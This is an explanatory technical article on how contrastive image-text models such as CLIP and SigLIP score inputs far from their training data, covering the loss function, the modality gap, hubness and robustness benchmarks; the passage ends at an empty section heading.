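# How contrastive multimodal models behave on inputs far from their training data

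## What a contrastive model computes, and what it means to be far from its training data

A contrastive multimodal model learns from pairs of items of different kinds, most often images and their captions. Training adjusts the model to give matching items similar vectors (lists of numbers) and mismatched items dissimilar ones. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. After training, a user can give the model any image and any sentence and get a score for how well they match. People use these scores to search photo collections, clean training data and label pictures, and they use the underlying vectors as input to image generators and language models.

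The training pairs are mostly web images and the text that appeared next to them. The model returns a match score even when an input is very different from these pairs. The score's reliability then depends on how the model computes it and how the input differs from the training pairs.

### Two encoders and one space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, neural networks that each turn an input into a vector called its embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a final linear step maps both networks' outputs to vectors with the same number of dimensions, which the model then rescales to length one. Embeddings therefore differ only in direction, and the match score is the cosine of the angle between two of them, their cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way,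 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product, so it takes little computation even over millions of items.

The rescaling removes differences in vector length that might have shown how strong the evidence was. A screen of static gets a vector exactly as long as a clear photograph of a dog does. Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, point out that CLIP gives one fixed score per pair and little information about uncertainty, and they add a separate statistical model on top of the embeddings to provide that information.

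Radford and his co-workers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet as training data. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that started from every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They had first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because the text around a web image can be almost anything. Training it only to match captions to images was four times as efficient as training it to predict even an unordered bag of the caption's words.

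### The contrastive loss

Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. The result is a table of N × N scores, over a billion of them, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ the embedding of its caption and $t$ a positive scale factor. Training lowers the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

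Both fractions are softmaxes, which turn a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The first is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$ from all the images. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both image-to-caption and caption-to-image matching.

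The scale $t$ is the inverse of the temperature. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax over 32,768 candidates. With $t=1$, a match with cosine 1 would get a probability of about 0.02% even if every other candidate had cosine −1. CLIP learns $t$ along with its other parameters, starting from 1/0.07, or about 14. The scale was capped at 100 because training became unstable above that.

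The loss counts every caption off the diagonal as wrong, including the caption of another dog. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption noisy and imperfect, but researchers generally accept it. A more important property for unfamiliar inputs is that adding the same constant to every cosine in the table doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in both fractions. Training with this loss therefore determines how scores compare with one another inside a batch, but not their overall level.

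Zhai's team named their SigLIP models after their sigmoid loss, which replaces the softmaxes with a separate binary classification for each cell of the table. The loss pushes $1/(1+e^{-(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)})$, where $b$ is a learned offset, towards one for true pairs and towards zero for all others. Each cell contributes to the loss separately, so the level of a score matters during training, not only its rank in the batch.

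### Zero-shot classification, with an example

The most common test of such a model is zero-shot classification, in which the model labels images without any training on labelled examples for the task. The user writes the possible labels as sentences, usually with a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds each sentence, the image encoder embeds the picture, and a softmax over the scaled cosines gives each label a percentage. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 classified 76.2% of the images correctly. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

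Radford and colleagues describe each pre-training step as a small classification task of the same form, with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The resemblance is close but not exact, because single-word captions were rare in their data, which makes a bare label a slightly unusual input. A bare label can also be ambiguous ("boxer" is a dog or an athlete). Using the sentence template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points.

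In a made-up example, a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat". Even true pairs have cosines well below 1 because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space (the modality gap). With the scale at 100, the scores become 27 and 24, and the first label gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. For an X-ray of a suitcase and the same two labels, the cosines drop to 0.18 and 0.15.

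| Image | Label | Cosine | Scaled by 100 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95% |
| Dog photograph | a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 5% |
| Suitcase X-ray | a photo of a dog | 0.18 | 18 | 95% |
| Suitcase X-ray | a photo of a cat | 0.15 | 15 | 5% |

The percentages are identical because, with two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between the cosines (0.03 both times) and the scale. At the scale CLIP had when training began, the same cosines would have given 61% and 39%. So a confidence of 95% means "dog rather than cat, at this scale", and doesn't show whether either label fits. If we add a third label for the suitcase, "an X-ray of luggage", with a cosine of 0.22, the dog label's share falls from 95% to under 2%, although its cosine hasn't changed.

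The drop from 0.27 to 0.18 is still present in the raw scores, but using it requires choosing a threshold, and the softmax discards it. SigLIP models usually have the same problem, even though their loss depends on the level of the scores. As *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, people usually apply a softmax over the offered labels to these models too. The offset $b$ then cancels, and the softmax again discards the level.

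### Five ways to be far from the training pairs

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training data. The term can mislead, because they often carry it over from a different model. ImageNet-Sketch, a popular test set of drawings, is called out-of-distribution because it differs from ImageNet's photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near duplicates of 0.04% of its drawings in ImageNet's training set and of 3.1% in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web that others have used to train open CLIP models. Saito and colleagues instead use the term for pictures whose class is missing from the list of candidate labels, including photographs of places and textures, which are common on the web. An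 input can be unfamiliar in at least five respects, so it helps to say which one is meant.

An input can be far from the training data because its style is new. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images that share a style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches. If the training data include photographs and paintings of dogs but no sketches of anything, a sketch of a dog comes from an unseen domain.

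An image can also be far from the training data when its elements are familiar but their combination is new. The same paper gives the example of training a model on photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, then testing it on sketches of dogs. Telling this case apart from a new style requires knowing exactly what was in the training set, which is hard to establish for a web collection of hundreds of millions of images.

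*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) counted how often the names of the ImageNet classes occur in the captions of YFCC-15M, a set of some 15 million photographs with text. Twenty-nine classes appeared fewer than ten times. Two dog breeds, the Kuvasz and the Dandie Dinmont Terrier, never appeared, but a CLIP model trained on that set still classified 48% and 20% of their pictures correctly, where guessing among 1,000 labels would give 0.1%. The count may have missed some mentions, and the training set may include photographs of these breeds whose captions don't name them. Accuracy also varies widely among the rare classes: one with three mentions reached 100%, and one with a single mention reached 0%. The relation between frequency and accuracy is smoother over many concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that performance rises with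 the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor.

Other inputs, usually called off-manifold, lie outside the set of natural images and sentences. Examples are a nearly blank picture with a few altered pixels, television static, and a string of random characters. For text, what counts as off-manifold depends on how the developers cleaned their data. Many photographs in YFCC100M, the larger collection of 100 million, have a camera filename such as 20160716_113957.JPG for a title. When the CLIP team kept only the photographs with natural English text, the collection shrank to 15 million. Training on the uncleaned version would have included many filenames as captions. Accuracy can measure how well a model handles a sketch or a rare terrier, because each has a correct label. Static has no correct caption, so an experiment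 can only measure how high the scores are and which labels receive the highest ones.

In the last case, no encoder produced the embedding from an input. Instead, a program can average several embeddings, shift one step by step to raise a score, or predict one from other measurements such as brain scans. CLIP's developers averaged the text embeddings of 80 templates per class, which gave another 3.5 points on ImageNet. There may be no sentence with that average as its embedding, but it lies close to 80 real embeddings, which is presumably why it works. However, the loss uses only the encoders' outputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the rest of the space.

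An input can be unfamiliar in several of these ways at once (a pencil sketch of a Kuvasz), and its distance from the training data is a matter of degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured this distance for each test image as the cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set, using the image encoder of another CLIP model. Drawings whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38 got the right label 35% of the time, and drawings with a duplicate in the training data up to 69%. Using that encoder seems reasonable for sketches, but less so for static, which is unfamiliar to the encoder too.

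The same input can also be far from one model's training data and close to another's. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report a search test with captions in 36 languages. A SigLIP model trained on English image-text pairs ranked the right image first for 16.0% of the captions, and its multilingual successor of the same size did so for 47.9%.

### Encoders and uses at the end of 2026

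The two model families that now matter most are SigLIP 2, Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, and MetaCLIP, now in its second version. SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss and adds a loss from a decoder that writes captions and locates objects. Late in training, it also adds two objectives that train the encoder to infer the full picture from parts of it. Its data come from a pool of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. Its largest version reaches 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training.

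Both families work well as vision encoders for language models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues paired each of 70 vision encoders with three small language models and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. SigLIP 2 came first with two of the language models and MetaCLIP 2 with the third. The original CLIP, five years old, placed 25th among the 210 combinations, ahead of every encoder trained on images alone. The language models had fewer than two billion parameters, so the ranking may not carry over to the largest systems. Large open models do use such encoders, though. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi 2.5 among those that build on SigLIP.

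Search is still the most direct use. *MultiHaystack* (2026), a benchmark for finding the right item among more than 40,000 images, videos and documents, tests CLIP and SigLIP 2, among other models. Contrastive training also applies to other kinds of pairs, such as sounds or protein sequences matched with written descriptions. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends a single SigLIP 2 encoder to video and audio.

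Filtering is less visible. Developers use contrastive models to choose which pairs the next model will learn from. For one of the small SigLIP 2 models, a larger model helped to score about 64,000 candidate pairs at each step of a final training stage, and only half of them went into the batch. Tschannen and colleagues also point out that the data for their closest rival, DFN, was selected by a filter network fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other standard test collections. An older model therefore partly determines which inputs are near to or far from a new model's training data.

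Image generators now rely less on contrastive embeddings. Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022, used CLIP to encode its text input. Later systems such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 added larger text encoders, and Qwen-Image uses a full language model to encode text, according to the survey of earlier work in *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026).

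Some language models now also work without a separate vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measures in nats, a unit of information, how much a model gains from an image when it predicts the accompanying text. Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, gains 0.53 to 0.76 nats depending on the settings. Recent models with an encoder gain 0.65 to 0.82, while the older LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its encoder, gains only 0.19. With the same image-token budget, a Gemma 4 model with an encoder gains 0.20 nats more than the one without, but the two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

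## What theory says about scores outside the training data

The contrastive loss has a known minimum. If training reached it, CLIP's match scores would show how often images and captions occur together in the training data. This result doesn't apply to inputs that never appear in the data.

### The ideal score

Let $p(u,v)$ be the probability that a random training pair consists of image $u$ and caption $v$, and let $p(u)$ and $p(v)$ be the probabilities of that image and that caption on their own. If images and captions had nothing to do with each other, the pair would occur with probability $p(u)\,p(v)$. The ratio

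$$r(u,v)=\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

therefore shows how much more often the two occur together than by chance.

In training, the model gets an image and N captions, one of them true and the rest random. Before we look at the captions, each has a probability of 1/N of being the true one. Once we know what they are, Bayes' rule changes the probability for caption $v_i$ to

$$\frac{r(u,v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(u,v_j)}$$

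The softmax in the loss has the same form, with $e^{s(u,v_i)}$ in place of $r(u,v_i)$, where $s$ is the cosine multiplied by the scale $t$. The loss is lowest when the two expressions agree for every set of captions, which requires $s(u,v)=\log r(u,v)+c(u)$. Here $c(u)$ can be any function of the image alone, because $e^{c(u)}$ cancels in the fraction. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) derived this result for a model that predicts later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier parts.

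The other half of CLIP's loss picks the right image for each caption, and there the same argument gives $s(u,v)=\log r(u,v)+d(v)$. Both can be true only if $c(u)$ equals $d(v)$ for every image and every caption, so both are the same constant $C$:

$$s^*(u,v)=\log r(u,v)+C$$

Statisticians call $\log r$ the pointwise mutual information. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the full proof.

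Suppose that 1% of the images show a dog, 1% of the captions mention one, and 0.8% of the pairs do both. The ratio of the joint frequency to the product of the separate frequencies is 80, and its natural logarithm is 4.4. For a breed that appears in one image in a million and one caption in a million, with 0.8 pairs in a million containing both, the ratio is 800,000 and the logarithm is 13.6. In both cases, 80% of the captions that mention the animal accompany an image of it, but with a logit scale of 100 the rare breed should have a cosine about 0.09 higher. Even a perfectly trained model's score would therefore measure how much a caption raises the probability of an image, rather than how well the caption describes it.

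SigLIP's sigmoid loss leads to the same logarithm. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives it for both kinds of loss. With the sigmoid loss, the constant added to it is fixed at the logarithm of the odds that a pair shown in training is a true one. If each image has one true caption among 32,768, the constant is about −10.4, so an ideal SigLIP score is above zero only if the pair occurs together more than 32,767 times as often as chance would predict.

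Some researchers use the density ratio $r$ directly. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) treats CLIP and SigLIP as ready-made estimators of $r$, for example to adapt a model to a new domain. The contrastive loss is less useful for estimating mutual information, which is the average of $\log r$ over true pairs. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the loss isn't a consistent estimator of mutual information. It also reports that a corrected loss doesn't produce better representations.

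### Inputs with no probability in training

If an image and a caption both occur in the data but never together, the ratio $r$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A real score can't reach minus infinity, but training pushes the score down. If the image has probability zero, $r$ is 0/0, which is undefined.

The proof by Gupta's team assumes that every pair has a positive probability, and its conclusion holds for "almost every" pair. This means that the exceptions must have a total probability of zero when images and captions are drawn independently from the training distribution. Television static is such an exception if it never occurs in training. Its scores with all captions could take any values without changing the expected loss.

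Error bounds have the same limit. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model's scores are always within $\Delta$ of the ideal, its classification loss changes by at most $2\Delta$. But the proof requires this accuracy only for images and captions with positive training probability, and it covers classification loss only on images from the same distribution.

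Almost every test image is literally outside the training data, since even a new photograph of a dog won't match a training image pixel for pixel. The theory avoids this problem by treating the training set as a sample from a larger distribution in which the new photograph also had some probability. A real model still has to generalize from the sample to the new photograph, and it can do so only because its encoder gives similar images similar vectors. The score for a sketch in an unseen style depends more heavily on this property. The score for an image of static depends only on the architecture, the initial weights and the course of training.

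Gupta and colleagues also compared independently trained models. The models' embeddings have different coordinates, but once the averages are shifted, a single rotation approximately maps one model's image embeddings onto another's. The same rotation, fitted only on images, also aligns the text embeddings. The shared ideal score helps explain this, because rotation doesn't change cosines. However, the five test sets contain mostly pets, textures and everyday objects, and neither the experiments nor the theorem give a reason to expect two models to agree about images of static.

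### The modality gap

The ideal score doesn't require image and caption embeddings to share a region of the space, and in practice they occupy separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, averaged CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings separately for 5,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, a standard dataset. The two averages were 0.82 apart. CLIP's embeddings have length one, so the maximum possible distance is 2. The researchers also found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

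Liang's team traced the gap between image and text embeddings to the encoders' random initialization. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from an untrained ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and embeddings bunch together even when the inputs are random noise. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so image and text embeddings start out apart.

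Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. When the researchers shifted the trained model's embeddings towards each other, the loss rose. At a higher temperature (a smaller scale $t$), however, closing the gap lowered the loss. In models they trained from scratch on MS COCO, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary initial weights, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but a gap forms during training even when the embeddings start close together.

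*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that captions are the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings. A caption leaves out most of what an image shows, and the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention. This limits how similar true pairs can become. The loss can then fall further only if mismatched pairs move apart, and the easiest way to do that is to move all images away from all texts.

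The researchers tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. Each caption named the digit and a varying number of these attributes. The gap was smaller when captions named more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. On CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images with text, removing half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap. Since the images stayed the same in both experiments, this is good evidence that missing information matters. When the researchers continued training on shortened captions, the gap grew more if they froze the temperature than if the model could adjust it. This fits the same explanation, because a wider gap and a higher temperature both make the softmax less confident, which suits captions that are harder to predict.

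The cause of the modality gap is still an open question. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even in an idealised experiment that excludes the causes proposed earlier, and attributes the gap to the contrastive loss itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs. Another proposed cause is that the embeddings initially use only a few of their dimensions. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) shows that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap, and offers a proof that the gap reduces robustness.

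Closing the gap between image and text embeddings after training doesn't help much. Schrodi and colleagues found that two coordinates of the embedding are enough to tell every image from every text, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the coordinates that differ most between images and texts. One reason is that image embeddings are arranged differently relative to each other than text embeddings are. For each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, they ranked the neighbouring classes once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings. About half the pairs of neighbours were in opposite order in the two rankings, as expected if the rankings were unrelated.

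### Why true pairs score only about 0.3

We can estimate the usual level of the scores from these measurements. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 between two arbitrary images in CLIP's image encoder, and of 0.51 between two arbitrary captions in its text encoder. These averages equal the squared lengths of the two mean vectors, apart from a negligible correction. If $m$ is the average cosine between an arbitrary image and an arbitrary caption, the squared distance between the means is

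$$0.82^2 = 0.47+0.51-2m$$

so $m$ is about 0.15. The three measurements may come from slightly different points in the network, which makes this a rough figure.

True pairs have to score higher than that, but only slightly at a scale of 100. To get 95% of the softmax against 32,767 wrong captions with equal scores, the true caption needs a scaled score 13.3 points above theirs, which is a difference in cosine of 0.13. If the wrong captions have a cosine of 0.15, the true caption needs 0.28. Raising the cosine of true pairs to 0.9 would barely lower the loss further unless some wrong captions scored close to the true one.

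Missing information also limits the score. If a photograph has four equally likely captions whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the best position for the image's embedding is in the middle of the four, where its cosine with each is 0.79.

A cosine of 0.3 between an image and a caption is a good match, while two unrelated photographs can easily have a higher cosine. Zero-shot classification mostly avoids this problem because the average text vector adds the same amount to every label's score and cancels in the softmax. A filter with a fixed threshold on the raw cosine lacks this protection, so when a new kind of image shifts all its scores at once, the filter would treat the shift as a better or worse match.

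### When contrastive training should be robust

Robustness theorems need a more detailed model of the data. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) divides image features into core features, which define the image's class, and spurious features, which usually accompany it. A cow's shape would be a core feature, and the grass behind it would be a spurious one. An ordinary classifier can learn to rely on the grass if nearly all the cows in its training images stand on it.

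Xue's team identified two ways in which contrastive training counteracts this. First, the model has to match each cow photograph with its own caption and reject the captions of other cows. If all the photographs contain grass, grass doesn't help tell them apart, so the model has to learn features that vary within the class. Second, if captions from other classes, such as horses, cars and houses, also mention grass, the model can learn grass as a separate feature and apply this to cows. Both mechanisms depend on captions that mention the relevant details, and the theory predicts that richer captions make the model more robust.

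The proofs use linear encoders and a simplified, linear version of the loss. They also assume that the test images contain the same features as the training images, in different combinations. The result is therefore relevant to a cow on a beach, and possibly to a familiar object in a familiar style if the two never occurred together in training. It doesn't cover a feature absent from all training images, such as the false colours of an X-ray scanner. The retraining experiments test how closely real encoders match the prediction.

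### What one vector per input can't represent

The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, a table of scores between many images and many captions has rank at most $d+1$, even after adding a constant to every score. Uesaka and colleagues point out that the table of ideal scores can have a much higher rank. If that rank is above 513, a model with 512-dimensional embeddings can't reproduce the ideal scores exactly, however long it trains.

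The embedding dimension limits the values of the scores more than their order. If 1,000 image-caption pairs are spaced evenly around a circle, with each caption at the same point as its image, two dimensions are enough for every image to match its own caption best. But each image's cosine similarity to its own caption is only 0.00002 higher than to the neighbouring captions, so at a scale of 100 the softmax gives them nearly equal probabilities.

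To get beyond the limit, Uesaka and colleagues represented each input as a set of weighted vectors and compared the sets with a nonlinear function. On average over 13 test sets, simple classifiers trained on the resulting features were more accurate than those trained on ordinary CLIP features, by 2.0 points when the models were trained on 3 million pairs and by 1.2 points with 12 million. But in zero-shot classification, their control version with a linear comparison reached 27.25%, against 27.04% for the nonlinear version. A linear comparison reduces each set to its weighted sum, which is a single vector, so the zero-shot gain over CLIP can't come from overcoming the limit.

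In *Is CLIP ideal? No. Can we fix it? Yes!*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that no CLIP-type embedding space can do any two of the following at once: represent basic image content, bind attributes to objects, represent spatial relations and represent negation. Binding is difficult, for example, because "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same concepts, so an embedding that adds up its concepts gives both sentences the same vector. An encoder doesn't have to add concepts, however, and the impossibility result depends on the geometric conditions that the proof uses to define a correct representation. The paper proposes keeping the separate vectors for image patches and words and computing the score from a map of all the similarities between them.

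This limit also applies to familiar images, but it matters more for unfamiliar combinations because the model can't rely on having seen the whole combination before.

### Reading typicality from the embedding

Since the match score can't show whether an input is familiar, some researchers look for signs of familiarity in the embedding itself. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, describe image and text embeddings as two ellipsoid-shaped shells, neither centred on the origin. They define an input's conformity as its average cosine similarity with a representative set of other inputs of the same modality. This average equals the dot product with the mean of the set, so computing it requires only one stored vector. Common subjects tend to lie nearer the mean. Levi and Gilboa attribute this to false negatives, which occur when a common subject appears several times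 in a batch and the loss treats the other captions that fit it as wrong.

*Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (Betser, Levi and Gilboa, 2025) also takes into account how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. A linear transformation, computed once from a reference set, gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one and removes the correlations between them. The transformed embeddings $z$ roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so their log-likelihood is

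$$\log p(z)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d\log 2\pi+\lVert z\rVert^2\right)$$

and a longer vector counts as less likely. If the approximation were exact, the squared length in 512 dimensions would average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and a value of 700 would be a clear warning.

Betser and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Their method is also inherently limited because it gives the likelihood of the embedding, which can differ greatly from that of the input. If the encoder embeds a meaningless picture among ordinary photographs, the picture gets a high likelihood. A photograph of a rare breed can get a low likelihood even though CLIP labels it correctly.

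Saito and colleagues use distance from labelled examples instead. Their statistical model gives a variance for each class, which is low near that class's examples and high elsewhere. The difference between the highest and lowest variance over all classes separated known from unknown images better than the variance for the predicted class alone. An image near one class has a low variance for that class and high variances for the rest, while an image far from all classes has high variances for every class. The unknown test images were ordinary photographs of other subjects, so we can't infer from this result how the method handles static.

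### Hubness

In spaces with many dimensions, a few items, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. Researchers usually measure this effect, called hubness, by counting the queries for which an item is among the top $k$ results. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often CLIP ranked each image among the top 15 for the captions of a retrieval test. It distinguishes good hubs, which fit many captions, from bad hubs, which don't, and from anti-hubs, which hardly ever appear in the top results. Fine-tuning reduced the bad hubs and the anti-hubs.

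The average score of an item over all queries is the dot product of its vector with the mean query vector. An item that happens to point towards that mean therefore has an advantage with every query, whatever its content. The ideal score would rule out the worst cases. For any caption $v$, the average of the ratio over all training images is

$$\sum_u p(u)\,r(u,v)=\sum_u \frac{p(u,v)}{p(v)}=1$$

So a caption can have a ratio of ten or more with at most a tenth of the images. Likewise, an image can have a ratio that high with at most a tenth of the captions, as long as the image has some probability in the training distribution. Static has none, so the loss doesn't prevent it from scoring well with every caption. The theory therefore doesn't rule out the images that researchers have built to match many captions at once.

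*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the remedies for hubs (items that match too many queries) into centring and scaling. Centring changes the position of the embeddings, while scaling lowers the hubs' scores. Scaling works better for search between images and text and needs no new training. However, it needs a bank of sample queries, and an item that is harmless for those queries can still be a hub for others. Labels can also become hubs. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) studies this effect in CLIP's class predictions after attempts to narrow the modality gap.

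### Assumptions that real models may not meet

The ideal-score derivation assumes unlimited data, a loss at its minimum and scores that can take any value. It also assumes that the wrong captions are independent random draws, which they aren't when a larger model helps choose the batch, as happened for one of the small SigLIP 2 models. The derivation doesn't cover SigLIP 2's additional training objectives either.

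Gupta and colleagues extend the result to models with different training sets, but only if the developers filtered images and captions independently, for example by removing blurred images and, separately, captions in the wrong language. Many developers instead keep a pair when an older contrastive model gives it a high match score. If that filter keeps a pair with probability $w(u,v)$, the factor $w(u,v)$ enters the ratio $r$, so the new model's ideal score depends partly on the old model's scores. If the old model gives certain unfamiliar pairs high scores by accident, the filter makes them more common in the new training set, and the new model learns to score them higher too.

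## How released models score on shifted and unfamiliar test sets

Most of what we know about how real encoders handle unusual inputs comes from running finished models on unusual test sets. CLIP's developers ran such tests in 2021, and the results gave the model its reputation for robustness.

### CLIP on variants of ImageNet

By 2021, researchers had collected several sets of images that show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar ways. ImageNet classifiers did badly on them. Across seven of these sets, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet's validation photographs. Radford and colleagues tested their best CLIP model on the same seven sets. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly on five of them. It also includes Noisy Student, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time, and a version of CLIP with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's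 labelled photographs.

| Test set | Images | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with trained classifier | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected in the same way | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ObjectNet | household objects in odd positions and places | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
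| ImageNet-R | renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white drawings | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind Noisy Student on ImageNet but 14 points ahead on renditions and 13 ahead on drawings. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs, it stayed behind. Its lead on these five sets therefore came mostly from pictures that aren't photographs. Radford's team thought that the result on renditions probably reflected the large amount of creative work in CLIP's training data. (CLIP's score on ImageNet-R is higher than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.)

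CLIP's lead was largest on the other two sets, which consist of video frames. This is partly because a zero-shot model can use the test set's own labels. An ImageNet classifier has no "person" class, so the usual procedure counts its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person".

### Effective robustness

Better ImageNet classifiers also tend to do better on shifted images, so a raw score on drawings mixes general skill with robustness. In 2020, Rohan Taori and other researchers found that the relation is regular enough to fit a line through it, after converting both accuracies to log-odds. They defined effective robustness as the accuracy above that line:

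$$\text{effective robustness}=a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with ImageNet accuracy $a$.

Suppose that ordinary models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet get 36% on a set of drawings, and those with 85% get 49%. A model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 60% on the drawings then has an effective robustness of 24 points. If further training changes its scores to 85% and 57%, its effective robustness drops to 8 points. Its score on the drawings fell by only 3 points, but the score expected of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy rose by 13.

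Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets by up to 75%. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features then raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, about three years of progress at the time, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Almost all the effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most like ImageNet. Radford's team asked whether the classifier had gained accuracy from patterns specific to ImageNet, but they had no confident answer.

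Effective robustness also depends on the choice of reference set. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Shi and others that used YFCC-15M as a second reference alongside ImageNet. With both references, none of the models, including the CLIP models, was significantly more robust than the others. One possible explanation is that ImageNet classifiers do especially well on ImageNet because they were trained on it, which makes their drop on other sets look larger, whereas zero-shot CLIP was not trained specifically for ImageNet.

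### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is one of the easiest tests in machine learning. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88.4% of them correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method, gets 92.5%. The developers searched CLIP's training data for near duplicates and for images with similar content, and found almost nothing that resembled an MNIST digit. They concluded that CLIP does little to make deep learning less brittle on unfamiliar data. It depends instead on the assumption that its training set is varied enough to make nearly every input familiar, which they called naive.

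This explanation is probably right but incomplete. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features gets 99.2% on MNIST, so the image encoder separates the ten digits almost perfectly despite having seen hardly any images like them. The weak point is matching these features to the text labels. Model size also matters. ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model trained on the same data, got only 56.0% of the digits right without a trained classifier.

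CLIP can also misread numbers for reasons other than unfamiliar style. It correctly read 51.0% of the house numbers in SVHN, a set of street photographs, and its developers attributed the errors to repeated digits and blurred, low-resolution images.

### Overlap with the training data

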